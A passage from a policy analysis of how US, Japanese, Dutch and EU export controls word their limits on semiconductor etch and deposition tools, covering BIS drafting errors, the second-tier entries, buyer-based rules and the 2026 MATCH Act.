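The original paragraph came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 governments that agree on common lists of sensitive goods and write them into national law. In 2001 the paragraph covered anisotropic plasma etchers that loaded wafers from cassette to cassette through a vacuum lock and used either magnetic confinement or electron cyclotron resonance. Magnetic confinement uses magnets to keep the plasma away from the chamber walls. Electron cyclotron resonance uses microwaves and a magnetic field to drive electrons in circles, which makes a dense plasma at low pressure. An inspector could look for either feature on a parts list, but an inductively coupled etcher, which makes its dense plasma with a coil, needs neither.

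By 2009 the text defined etchers by their results rather than by the type of plasma they used. It covered those designed or optimised to produce features of 180 nm or less to within 5%, or to leave fewer than 0.04 particles per square centimetre of wafer, about 28 on a 300 mm wafer. However, chipmakers had been producing 180 nm chips for about ten years by then.

In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, told BIS that comparable etchers were available from China. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2015), BIS consulted other agencies and exporters, then visited a Chinese company whose etchers met the parameters and a foundry that used a Chinese-made etcher. To drop the control, BIS had to find that a non-US source could actually supply such tools in sufficient quantity and at comparable quality, making the control ineffective. It reached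 that conclusion in February 2015. An etcher in use at a foundry is much better evidence than a brochure, but the notice names neither company and gives no sales or test figures.

BIS then needed the other Wassenaar governments to agree to the deletion. While it waited, it let exporters ship the etchers to civilian users in China under a licence exception called CIV. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) misstates the reason for this step, saying that the etchers "no longer warrant CIV eligibility" because equivalent tools were available in China. BIS evidently meant that they no longer warranted control, which is how the same document explains the matching change for software. Wassenaar members agreed to the deletion in December 2015, and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign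 National Review Requirements* (2016) put it into US law on 20 September 2016, 26 months after SEMI's submission.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added the current etch controls to the empty paragraph. It argued that only Wassenaar members made the "atomically precise" etchers the new controls described. In effect, it responded to the 2015 finding by changing the parameters to cover tools it believed China couldn't make.

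That argument has weakened since. Fuller found AMEC offering etchers for non-critical steps at 5 nm in 2023, and by 2025 the company was selling etchers for memory holes with aspect ratios of 60:1, twice the threshold in 3B993.c.1. In 2026 a case for foreign availability therefore looks plausible for some second-tier etchers, but it is harder to make for 3B001.c.1.c. That case would require a Chinese etcher with a pulsed source, a valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds and a chuck with 20 elements, plus evidence that factories can buy it in quantity. A company's claim to serve a node doesn't establish any of this, because a non-critical step may not need all three parts.

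Deleting and refilling a paragraph can also leave related paragraphs out of date. Paragraph 3B001.e covers the vacuum frames that join several controlled tools. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) emptied 3B001.c in 2016, it also removed the reference to etchers from 3B001.e, as it explained at the time. It didn't restore the reference when it refilled 3B001.c in 2023. A frame for the newly controlled etch and deposition tools was therefore outside 3B001.e, although it might still have needed a licence as a specially designed component. BIS added both kinds of tool to 3B001.e in December 2024. But a technical note there still lists "deposition, implant or thermal processing" as tool functions, without the word "etch" that BIS removed in 2016. The omission probably does no harm, because the list only gives examples.

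### Comments on the October 2022 wording

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its chipmaking controls in October 2022 as an interim final rule, putting them into force first and asking for comments afterwards. BIS received 43 comments, and a year later it answered those on chipmaking equipment under 63 topics. Only six of these topics concern the text of 3B090, the original tool entry. The table lists the comments on particular paragraphs and what happened to each.

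| October 2022 paragraph | Comment | Change in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| a.1, cobalt electroplating | Misses electroless plating | BIS added electroless plating |
| a.2, CVD of cobalt or tungsten | Covers tungsten tools that factories have used at 90 nm and above for decades | BIS limited the tungsten part to selective bottom-up growth |
| a.6, sputtering of thin cobalt layers | Covers tools in wide use at 65 nm | BIS dropped the paragraph |
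| a.7, work function metals | Needs clearer wording | BIS declined the proposed text but made the parameters more specific |
| a.11, filling narrow gaps by ALD | Covers tools that factories have used for older chips for more than a decade | BIS declined the proposed text but removed cobalt and made other changes |

Paragraph a.6 is an example of a parameter that limits almost nothing. It covered sputtering equipment "capable of" depositing no more than 10 nm of cobalt on top of a copper or cobalt wire. Almost any tool that can sputter cobalt would have met this condition, because sputtering time largely determines thickness. A tool that deposits 0.5 nm of cobalt a second lays down 10 nm in 20 seconds, and an operator who wants less can stop sooner. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the paragraph wasn't confined to advanced chips, and didn't write a replacement.

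BIS's objection to "capable of" in the tungsten paragraph led to the widest change, which replaced the phrase with forms of "designed" in several other deposition paragraphs. BIS also replaced "between" two temperatures with "greater than" one and "less than" the other, because "between 100 and 500 °C" leaves it unclear whether a process at exactly 500 °C counts, while "less than 500 °C" plainly excludes it.

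When BIS rewrote a.11, now 3B001.d.7, it narrowed the paragraph by removing cobalt and replacing "capable of", but widened it by deleting the condition that the gap have an aspect ratio above 5:1. The old text required a fill free of voids, which someone would have had to cut open a wafer to check. The new text covers ALD tools designed to fill "an entire interconnect" with tungsten, or to deposit tungsten in a channel less than 40 nm wide.

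Some of BIS's replies would have misled commenters. BIS told the commenter on a.7 that the control had moved to 3B001.d.12, and the commenter on a.11 that it had moved to 3B001.d.11. Elsewhere in the same document, BIS traces a.7 to d.8 and a.11 to d.7, and the text of the controls matches those numbers. A toolmaker that relied on the reply would have checked its ALD machine against a paragraph on selective metal growth. BIS kept existing licences valid after the renumbering but required exporters to use the new numbers on shipping documents, so a wrong number could easily have ended up in company records.

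A misplaced bracket caused a similar problem in a sentence explaining d.7. As printed, the sentence includes tools for ALD "in channels of specified width" among those that BIS does not control, although d.7 expressly covers them. Removing the first closing bracket makes the sentence agree with d.7.

BIS took comments on the October 2023 text until that December. In its next major revision, a year later, BIS changed the text but said it was still reviewing those comments. The document doesn't show which of the changes below began as a comment from industry.

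### What BIS rewrote in December 2024

The October 2023 version of 3B001.d.4, on systems that deposit metal in several steps, required a "high vacuum" of 0.01 pascals or less, or an inert environment, between steps. BIS deleted the condition because transfer pressure varies from system to system. The deletion also makes it harder to avoid the control by splitting a sequence between machines. Two machines that passed a wafer between them through ordinary air clearly failed the old vacuum condition, but now BIS only has to show that they form a "system".

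BIS gave the same explanation for 3B001.d.12, which covers tools that grow metal selectively without a barrier, but the old wording there had a more basic fault. It required the tool to deposit the metal either at 0.01 pascals or less or in an "inert gas environment", and didn't mention transfer between chambers. Chemical deposition of tungsten needs reactive gases, usually at far higher pressures, so the condition, read literally, excluded most of the tools capable of this deposition.

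The same condition appeared in 3B001.d.11, the paragraph that BIS withdrew. It covered equipment that deposited a layer of tungsten nitride and then a layer of tungsten, with the tungsten step above 133.3 pascals. That pressure is more than 13,000 times the vacuum limit in the paragraph's opening line. The paragraph also allowed an inert gas environment instead of a vacuum, but the gases that deposit tungsten aren't inert. BIS said only that the parameters "do not control the targeted SME" (semiconductor manufacturing equipment) and that d.7, d.8 and d.10 do. The paragraph may have failed because of the contradiction over pressure, or because the tools BIS wanted to control don't use tungsten nitride. An engineer who checked the paragraph's conditions against one real machine would probably have found the problem before publication.

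The epitaxy paragraph, 3B001.a.4, changed more than any other that BIS kept:

| Condition | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Silicon or silicon germanium, with or without carbon | Silicon or silicon germanium |
| Chambers | Multiple chambers, including one for precleaning | A preclean chamber and a deposition chamber |
| Between steps | High vacuum, or water and oxygen each below 0.01 pascals | No condition |
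| Temperature | "Operating temperature" of 685 °C or below | Chamber designed to operate at 958 K (685 °C) or below |

BIS says it didn't intend to change the scope, and it asked companies whether the new text covers more or fewer systems. On its face, it covers more. For example, a system that moves wafers through nitrogen with a water vapour partial pressure of 0.02 pascals failed the 2023 condition but can meet the 2024 text. The new text also removes carbon-doped silicon from the list of materials, but BIS explains that silicon epitaxy still includes it, so the removal doesn't reduce the scope.

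Even the conversion to kelvin introduced a small discrepancy, since 685 °C is 958.15 K. A chamber whose lowest operating temperature is exactly 685 °C meets the Celsius figure in brackets but not the kelvin figure before it. A drafter should use one unit in the legal condition and label any other as approximate.

When BIS tightened the limits in 3B001.d.14, on films of silicon and carbon, it also corrected the wording about aspect ratio. The 2023 text listed "an aspect ratio greater than 5:1" among the properties of the deposited film, but the ratio that matters is that of the hole. A film 5 nm thick on the wall of a hole 300 nm deep is 60 times as tall as it is thick, however wide the hole is. The new wording refers to a film "in features with an aspect ratio greater than 5:1". It still makes the same mistake with the pitch between features, which it lists as a property of the film.

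The 2023 version of 3B001.d.5 covered tools for carbon hard masks more than 100 nm thick with a stress below 450 megapascals. The 2024 version raised the thickness threshold to 2 micrometres and replaced the stress limit with a density above 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre. BIS gives no reason, but stress was an awkward criterion because engineers usually write compressive stress as a negative number, so a badly stressed film at −900 megapascals is literally "less than 450". The new thickness threshold also removes many tools from the first tier. For example, a tool designed for low-stress masks 500 nm thick with a density of 1.75 met the old paragraph but now falls in the second tier.

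BIS narrowed 3B001.d.3, which covers making a metal contact in a single chamber, by adding the words "surface treatment" before "plasma process." The earlier text required a tungsten layer and a plasma process using hydrogen, so a chamber that used hydrogen plasma only to deposit the tungsten could arguably meet both conditions with one operation. Now the tool must treat the surface as well as deposit the metal. BIS also changed the phrase "hydrogen (H2), including" ammonia, which is a different gas, to list the gases as alternatives. It left the old wording in 3B001.d.4.a.

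BIS made one of its most useful corrections in the definition of an advanced DRAM chip. The October 2023 test was a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, which a company calculated from the area of a memory cell:

half-pitch = √(cell area ÷ cell size factor)

The factor was 4, 6 or 8, depending on the chip's architecture. A cell of 2,000 square nanometres has a half-pitch of 22.4 nm with a factor of 4, 18.3 nm with 6 and 15.8 nm with 8, so the factor determined whether it fell within the old 18 nm limit. In December 2024 BIS dropped the factor and set a limit on the area itself, 0.0019 square micrometres (1,900 square nanometres). This was close to the old limit for chips with a factor of 6, which worked out at 6 × 18², or 1,944 square nanometres. BIS has since raised the limit to 0.0026 square micrometres (as of August 2026), which brings in chips with larger cells.

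The same revision added an alternative test based on memory density, which contained a new error. The threshold was 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, but a note required companies to measure capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. A 16-gigabit chip of 50 square millimetres has a density of 0.32 gigabits per square millimetre and meets the test. Someone who followed the note would divide 2 gigabytes by 50, get 0.04, and conclude that the chip was well below the threshold.

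### Slips in the current entries

The most serious drafting error in the deposition entries is in 3B001.d.19 and 3B993.d.4, which cover tools that deposit insulators for DRAM capacitors. BIS explains that these materials need two metal precursors, but the entries require "more than two". A tool can make the stack of zirconium and aluminium oxides described earlier with one precursor for each metal, so that tool fits BIS's explanation but falls outside both entries as written.

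Exporters classify a tool by the text of the entry, so the explanation can't extend the entry to machines its wording leaves out. The simplest correction is to change "more than two" to "two or more". BIS used an equivalent form in 3B001.d.8, which requires "more than one metal source". The eCFR still contained "more than two" on 12 August 2026, more than 20 months after publication.

The aspect ratio of "1:1.8" in 3B001.d.17, on insulators between wires, also remains unchanged. BIS's explanation repeats the figure, but the feature sizes suggest whether depth or width was meant to come first. At a pitch of 24 nm, a wire and the gap beside it are each about 12 nm wide. The minimum depth is then about 6.7 nm if depth comes first, or about 21.6 nm if width does. Chipmakers usually make their narrowest copper wires roughly twice as tall as they are wide, so BIS probably meant a depth-to-width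 ratio of 1.8:1.

The garbled wording of 3B001.d.10 makes its scope unclear. The entry covers equipment for ALD or CVD "of plasma enhanced of low fluorine tungsten". This most naturally means that the tool must use a plasma, but the word order attaches "plasma enhanced" to the tungsten instead of the process. The maker of a tool without plasma and the official reviewing it could therefore disagree about whether the tool is controlled.

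A missing unit caused less trouble in the December 2024 text on imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist with a mould. Paragraph 3B001.f.5 covers machines with an overlay accuracy "less (better) than 1.5" but gives no unit. The second-tier paragraph and BIS's explanation both specify nanometres. Even with the unit added, a machine rated at exactly 1.5 nm would fall in neither tier, because the first covers machines below 1.5 nm and the second covers those above it. BIS avoided this gap for optical scanners by using "less than or equal to" in one tier and "greater than" in the other.

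### The same tools in other countries' words

The wording of foreign control lists also affects how US controls apply. BIS claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made tools bound for China, but it waives its licence requirement for exports from listed partner countries and from any other country with "equivalent controls". Equivalence depends on which machines each control covers, and a single extra condition can change which machines those are.

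Japan and the Netherlands introduced tool controls in 2023, before BIS's October rule. Japan's text lists the same three parts for anisotropic etchers as 3B001.c.1.c, with the same limits of 300 milliseconds and 20 temperature elements. The Dutch text covers epitaxy and ALD tools, the main products of the Dutch company ASM International. The Dutch epitaxy item included the vacuum condition that BIS deleted in 2024. The European Union added etch, ALD and epitaxy tools to its common list in 2025.

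The close match suggests that the governments shared drafts, as does an error in the US text. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a technical note that referred to "3.B.1.f.1.b", which is Wassenaar's numbering format. BIS corrected this to the US format, 3B001.f.1.b, in 2024.

When one country copies another's control text, later corrections to the original don't change the copy. After BIS removed the vacuum condition from its epitaxy paragraph, the Dutch condition stayed until the Dutch government changed it. Until then, a system with slightly damp nitrogen in its transfer chamber could meet the American description but not the Dutch one. Identical wording can also have different effects in different jurisdictions. The US definition of "specially designed" includes detailed exclusions for parts, but EU law has no matching definition, so a valve that one of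 those exclusions exempts in the United States could still need a licence in Europe.

Translation also introduces errors, often about whether a threshold includes the stated number. In Japanese, 2以上 means "two or more", but translators often render it as "more than two", which excludes two. The wording of 3B001.d.19 contains the same mistake, though nothing indicates that translation caused it. The risk is greater in the European Union, where the law exists in 24 languages and every version has equal authority. Drafters can reduce the risk by writing thresholds with symbols, such as "≥ 2", and by giving a worked example of a tool that just meets the condition.

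### Checking explanations against the rule

Most people first read about an entry in a summary, and at least one published summary of the US controls swaps the meanings of "anisotropic" and "isotropic". An engineer who relied on it would run the wrong check on each tool and get an irrelevant answer. They would test a fin etcher for its selectivity to silicon germanium, and count the heating elements in a tool that frees silicon sheets.

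The official explanations contain mistakes of the same kind. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the features in 3B001.c.1.a, c.1.b and c.1.c produce vertical edges, although c.1.a covers isotropic etching. It said a note on pulsed plasma applied to c.1.b, but the note refers to c.1.c. It also said it had added the words "by performing" to the paragraph on cobalt and tungsten fill, but they don't appear there. In 2024 BIS twice typed 3B993 instead of 3D993, so its account of new lithography software refers to "3B993.c" and "3B993.d", which are the second-tier etch and deposition paragraphs.

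BIS also makes corrections that it doesn't announce. In October 2023 the copper sputtering step in 3B001.d.4.d had an upper pressure limit of 13.33 kilopascals. In December 2024 the limit was 13.33 pascals, a thousandth of the earlier figure, and BIS's explanation doesn't mention the change. The old number was plainly a mistake, because at 13.33 kilopascals the copper atoms would collide with gas so often that few would reach the wafer. The correction probably didn't change any working tool's category. But a company that updated its classification software from the explanation alone, without comparing the two texts line by line, would still have the wrong limit.

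## What to do when no parameter separates advanced from mature tools

Sometimes the same etch tool makes holes for both older and advanced memory chips. A drafter who still wants to restrict it can keep the technical description but require a licence only for certain buyers, regulate the factory instead of the machine, or control a crude parameter such as wafer size and accept that this will also catch mature tools. BIS already combines the first two approaches. Members of Congress have backed the third, and by December 2026 they were close to passing a law that would take some of these decisions away from BIS.

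### A second tier

By 2024 the first-tier list included tools that factories also used for older chips. Requiring a licence for all of China conflicted with BIS's aim of restricting advanced-node production without significantly affecting commercial supply chains. But releasing the tools completely would have let advanced factories buy them freely. In December 2024 BIS therefore moved them to the second-tier entry 3B993, where the licence requirement depends on the buyer and the use. (The other second-tier entry, 3B994, contains no etch or deposition tools.)

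BIS moved three etch and deposition paragraphs:

| Paragraph now | Tool | Use in advanced chips | Use in older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B993.c.1 | Etch tools for deep, narrow holes in dielectrics | NAND with 128 layers or more | NAND with fewer layers |
| 3B993.d.1 | Deposition tools for silicon-carbon films, using remote radicals | Insulation between closely spaced parts of a transistor | The same job at wider spacing |
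| 3B993.d.2 | Batch furnaces for similar films | The same | The same |

In each case the older and newer uses differ only in degree.

The second tier also extended controls to some tools that fall short of the first-tier thresholds, such as the anisotropic etch tools in 3B993.c.3. BIS could set looser thresholds there because most buyers of mature tools need no licence.

Suppose Chinese factories order 100 deep-hole etch tools in a year, 80 for plants that say they make older memory and 20 for plants known to make advanced memory. Sellers would need licences for all 100 under the first tier but only for the 20 under the second. If five of the other 80 go to a plant secretly making advanced memory, the second tier would miss five of the 25 tools that BIS wanted to stop.

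The parameters therefore only identify which machines call for a closer look at the buyer. The exporter has to both classify the machine and investigate the buyer, and a mistake about the buyer can make even a perfectly drafted description ineffective.

### Regulating the factory

BIS has three main rules that depend on the factory or the company. Under its end-use rule, section 744.23 of its regulations, an exporter may need a licence if it knows a tool will help make advanced-node chips in China. Section 744.6 restricts what US citizens and companies can do to support that production, even when the equipment isn't American. The third rule is the Entity List, which names companies that cannot receive US items without a licence. BIS marks some of them with Footnote 5, which extends the requirement to certain foreign-made tools.

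Rules based on the destination factory can cover machines that no technical entry would catch. As McGuire describes the US rules, they block shipments of any US tool to an advanced Chinese factory, even if the tool isn't advanced. A toolmaker can't avoid the licence requirement by slowing a valve or removing a heated element.

But the exporter has to find out what the factory makes. This is harder than testing its own valve, because a toolmaker can't easily inspect a customer's production line. Companies asked BIS to identify the factories publicly, and in December 2024 BIS added many companies to the Entity List. It also told exporters to keep checking customers that weren't on the list, and published eight new warning signs to look for.

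A factory can also change what it makes after the tools arrive. McGuire says new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, publicly described as 28 nm projects, are pushing well below 28 nm. McGuire doesn't give the evidence, and "below 28 nm" could mean a planar 22 nm process, which BIS doesn't class as advanced. A clearer example from McGuire is Huali, a Chinese chipmaker that was not on the Entity List and was developing a 7 nm process with fins, which would meet BIS's definition of advanced.

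Companies can also pass tools to each other or buy through affiliates. McGuire reports that some unlisted factories linked to Huawei are across the street from listed ones. A licence condition can forbid a transfer between them, but US officials are unlikely to detect one.

Naming buyers takes time as well. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Lam may have redirected some sales between 2023 and 2024 from restricted companies to newer ones that had taken their place. BIS didn't restrict the newer companies until later, possibly December 2024. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. If a new factory installs ten controlled tools a month and BIS takes a year to list it, the factory will have 120 tools by then.

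The committee found that 45% of the combined Chinese revenue of four of the five largest toolmakers from 2022 to 2024 came from companies that were restricted when it reported. Some of those sales took place before the buyer was restricted, so the figure shows how much equipment a company can buy before the government acts, rather than how often the rules failed.

A listing's strictness also depends on its licensing policy. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 but kept granting licences for some tools.

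When BIS applies buyer rules strictly, they appear to work. According to McGuire, US toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted factories in the three months after BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made tools in December 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that strict listings limit what the listed companies can buy. To close some of the gaps, the committee recommends automatically restricting every affiliate of a listed chipmaker, allowing sales only to the final user, and tracking where tools are.

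### Controlling every 300 mm tool

The committee and McGuire proposed a country-wide control on 300 mm tools in October and November 2025. They want BIS to stop trying to distinguish advanced tools from mature ones. The control would cover almost all the tools that handle wafers in advanced factories.

McGuire doesn't count the older factories that a control on 300 mm tools would affect. Because most factories at 90 nm and below use 300 mm tools, the control would cover tools for five generations of logic chips older than the advanced threshold: 90, 65, 45/40, 32/28 and 22/20 nm. Wafer size doesn't depend on the node. Some companies make analogue and power chips on 300 mm wafers because they yield more chips than smaller wafers, and the control would apply to those companies' tools too.

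The 300 mm threshold also covers more tools than the House Select Committee on the CCP says it wants to control, which are those for "advanced and foundational" chips. The committee defines foundational logic as anything above 16/14 nm and up to 40 nm. It classes 45, 65 and 90 nm chips as legacy, but many of the factories that make them use 300 mm wafers.

McGuire welcomes this wider reach because China's share of the world's mature chip production is growing, from 34% in 2023 to 47% by 2027 in a projection McGuire cites. Almost 60% of the mature-chip factories that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. McGuire adds that 90 nm is roughly the best a Chinese factory could do with only Chinese equipment. The 300 mm threshold would therefore restrict foreign tools in the range where China most needs them.

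A 300 mm control would be easy to check and hard to design around. A toolmaker can't sell a 200 mm machine to a 300 mm factory, however good its plasma source is. But some toolmakers sell machines that can be set up for either size, so the drafter would have to choose the linking phrase carefully. "Designed for 300 mm wafers" might leave out a machine shipped in its 200 mm configuration, while "capable of processing 300 mm wafers" would probably cover it. The entry should also cover conversion kits, so that a customer couldn't buy the larger wafer-handling parts separately.

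McGuire would also require a licence to export anything in 3B993 or 3B994 to anywhere in China. For etch and deposition, this would add little to a full 300 mm control, because most of the tools in 3B993 process 300 mm wafers. It makes more sense as a narrower alternative to that control. An etch tool with 19 heated elements would then need a licence for any Chinese buyer, but one with nine would still not be covered.

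### Lost sales, foreign substitutes and acting alone

The toolmakers' most obvious objection is that they would lose revenue. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected figures from the five largest: Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etch, deposition and other tools. Together they sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in their 2024 financial years. That was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022.

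| Companies | China sales | Includes |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, 2024 | Over $20 billion | Etch, deposition and inspection |
| Tokyo Electron, 2024 | Over $5.5 billion | Etch, deposition, coating and cleaning |
| ASML, 2024 | Over $11.5 billion | Mainly lithography |
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, 2025 | $19 billion | Etch, deposition and inspection |

The 2024 figures come from McGuire, and the 2025 figure from Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Without ASML, the 2024 total is about $25.5 billion. This is an upper limit for etch and deposition, because KLA makes inspection tools and the other companies sell more than etch and deposition equipment. A control on 300 mm tools would also let the companies keep their 200 mm business.

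Lost sales matter to governments as well as shareholders, because toolmakers pay for research out of revenue. If a company earns 40% of its revenue in China, loses all of it and keeps spending the same share of revenue on research, its research budget falls by 40%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because if Chinese factories made fewer chips, factories elsewhere would probably make more and need tools to do it. The committee says some toolmakers admit they don't need the Chinese market for long-term growth, which weakens the objection, though less so for the first few years.

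A second objection is that other suppliers would take over the sales, as has already happened with buyer rules. McGuire reports that from 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that US firms could not supply, while their total Chinese revenue grew by only half. A US-only 300 mm control on etch tools would give Tokyo Electron a similar opportunity. To prevent this, the US would have to either persuade Japan to adopt the same control or apply US law to Japanese machines.

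Chinese toolmakers could gain too. Their share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Those figures stop a year after the first broad US controls, so they can't show how much the controls contributed. The committee argues that tighter controls would change little because China already spends so heavily on its own tools, including at least $48 billion in the latest round of its main state chip fund. But toolmakers also need customers, and a factory has little reason to help a local company fix a worse etch tool unless a ban stops it from buying Lam's.

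Chinese competition could also give toolmakers legal grounds to challenge the control. BIS dropped its first etch entry after finding that a Chinese company made comparable tools. A 300 mm control would cover dozens of kinds of machine, and toolmakers could seek the same finding for each kind that China already makes well.

### What the MATCH Act would do

A bill in Congress would write some of the scope of the tool controls into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, appeared on 2 April 2026. It required country-wide controls on several named kinds of tool "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Three of them concerned etching and deposition:

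- tools that etch or deposit material for through-silicon vias
- cryogenic etch tools, which chill the wafer and are useful for deep memory holes
- cobalt deposition tools

BIS controls via etch tools only if they meet conditions on speed, uniformity and aspect ratio. The bill left out those conditions, so it would have covered slow and uneven tools too. It would also have covered all cobalt sputtering tools, although BIS had dropped its paragraph on thin sputtered cobalt in 2023. The bill didn't define "cryogenic", so a toolmaker whose wafer chuck ran at −30 °C couldn't have known whether the bill covered its machine.

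The bill also covered every item in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 unless officials excluded it. That would have put the second-tier etch and deposition tools under controls for the whole of China.

Later in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) replaced this text. It dropped the three named groups and the etch and deposition paragraphs of 3B993. It kept 3B001, 3B002 and the second-tier paragraph on immersion scanners, but removed that paragraph's overlay condition. According to BillTrack50, the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the substitute further and approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April.

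The substitute still includes all of 3B001, although Tom's Hardware describes immersion scanners as the only tools left under the country-wide ban. Most of the etch and deposition tools in 3B001 already need a licence for China. The substitute would add a licence requirement for servicing and write a presumption of denial into law. The presumption would matter most for via etch tools in 3B001.c.4, because BIS currently reviews some of those applications case by case. Existing Chinese factories that belong to foreign companies would be exempt.

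Officials could add other tools if they found that no country of concern made them in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Because this test uses the state of the market as a parameter, a toolmaker can't apply it from its own specification sheet, and the result can change even if the tool doesn't. Officials could also reasonably disagree about what is "comparable". AMEC, for example, sells etch tools for memory holes with aspect ratios of 60:1, while the most advanced tools exceed 100:1.

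Under the substitute, officials would also consider separate controls on electrostatic chucks, some radio-frequency generators and the networks that connect generators to a plasma. These parts help distinguish advanced etch tools from simpler ones. Controlling them separately would also make it harder for Chinese toolmakers, who still buy many such parts abroad, to build their own machines.

The substitute includes equipment that already requires a licence, with a presumption of denial, for "any destination in a country of concern", but "any" is ambiguous. If it means every destination, the provision adds little to 3B001. If it means at least one, the provision could include almost any US tool, because even a mature tool needs a licence when it is going to a restricted factory. The narrower reading is more likely, because the drafters would have had little need to list the scanner paragraph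 separately under the broader one.

The substitute also refers to the entries as they stood on 1 January 2026. If BIS later narrowed a paragraph that caught too many mature tools, as it did with tungsten deposition in 2023, the old wording would still apply under the Act unless Congress amended it. The Act would expire after five years, which limits how long a mistake could last.

The substitute goes much further in restricting buyers. It would restrict exports to three groups: Chinese factories that make advanced-node chips, factories of SMIC, CXMT and the NAND maker YMTC that were already under US restrictions, and Chinese toolmakers. The restrictions would apply to any item that US law can cover, so an older etch tool could need a licence even though the bill does not describe it.

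The sponsors answer the objection about acting alone by giving allies a deadline. Under the April substitute, allied governments would have 240 days to adopt matching controls, after which the United States would extend its own rules to their companies' tools. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill on 30 November 2026. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Zeiss, which makes ASML's lenses, warned that the measures could disrupt global supply chains.

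As of 5 December 2026, the bill was not law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to attach three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill that month (House Republican Conference, *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

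Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders in both chambers had agreed to include the MATCH Act. Negotiators had also replaced a ban on servicing restricted tools with a requirement that companies get US permission. Faisal gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, not 240, so the April substitute is not a reliable guide to the final text. Congress had not yet released that text, and the treatment of second-tier etch and deposition tools could still change.

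### Comparing the options

| Option | Advanced tools missed | Mature tools caught | Ease of checking | Room for redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second tier, for certain users and uses | Tools sold to advanced factories that nobody has identified | Few, since most mature factories need no licence | Hard, because the exporter must check both machine and buyer | Some, around the published thresholds |
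| End-use and named-buyer rules | The same | Mature tools bound for restricted factories | Easy for a named buyer, hard for others | None in the machine, but buyers can use new companies |
| Second tier for all of China | Tools below the second-tier thresholds | Many, including etch tools for older memory | As hard as the present entries | Some |
| All 300 mm tools, for all of China | Almost none | Most tools for factories at 90 nm and below | Easy | Very little |
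| MATCH Act, April substitute | Second-tier etch and deposition tools sold to factories outside its buyer rules | Few by description, more through the buyer rules | Easy for named buyers, hard for the market test | About as much as 3B001 allows |

The first two options both depend on knowing what the buyer does, so using them together gives less protection than it seems to. The 300 mm control depends much more on allied governments, because it covers many tools that Japanese companies also make.

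Suppose an unlisted Chinese factory that makes 28 nm chips orders four silicon etch tools from a US company. Three of them process 300 mm wafers and have pulsed power and 250-millisecond valves, but their chucks have 20, 19 and 9 heated elements respectively. The fourth is a simple 200 mm machine. The table shows which tools would need a licence.

| Etch tool | Present rules | Second tier for all of China | All 300 mm tools | MATCH Act, April substitute |
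|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm, 20 elements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 300 mm, 19 elements | No | Yes | Yes | Only if officials add it |
| 300 mm, 9 elements | No | No | Yes | Only if officials add it |
| 200 mm | No | No | No | Only if officials add it |

If the factory later starts making 14 nm chips and BIS puts it on the Entity List, the US company will need a licence to sell it any of the four. The factory will still have the machines it has already bought, but BIS can restrict the supply of US parts and servicing for them. McGuire says US companies have stopped servicing tools at advanced Chinese factories, while allied companies largely continue. Until allied governments restrict servicing too, a factory that expects to be listed has a reason to buy Japanese etch tools from the start.
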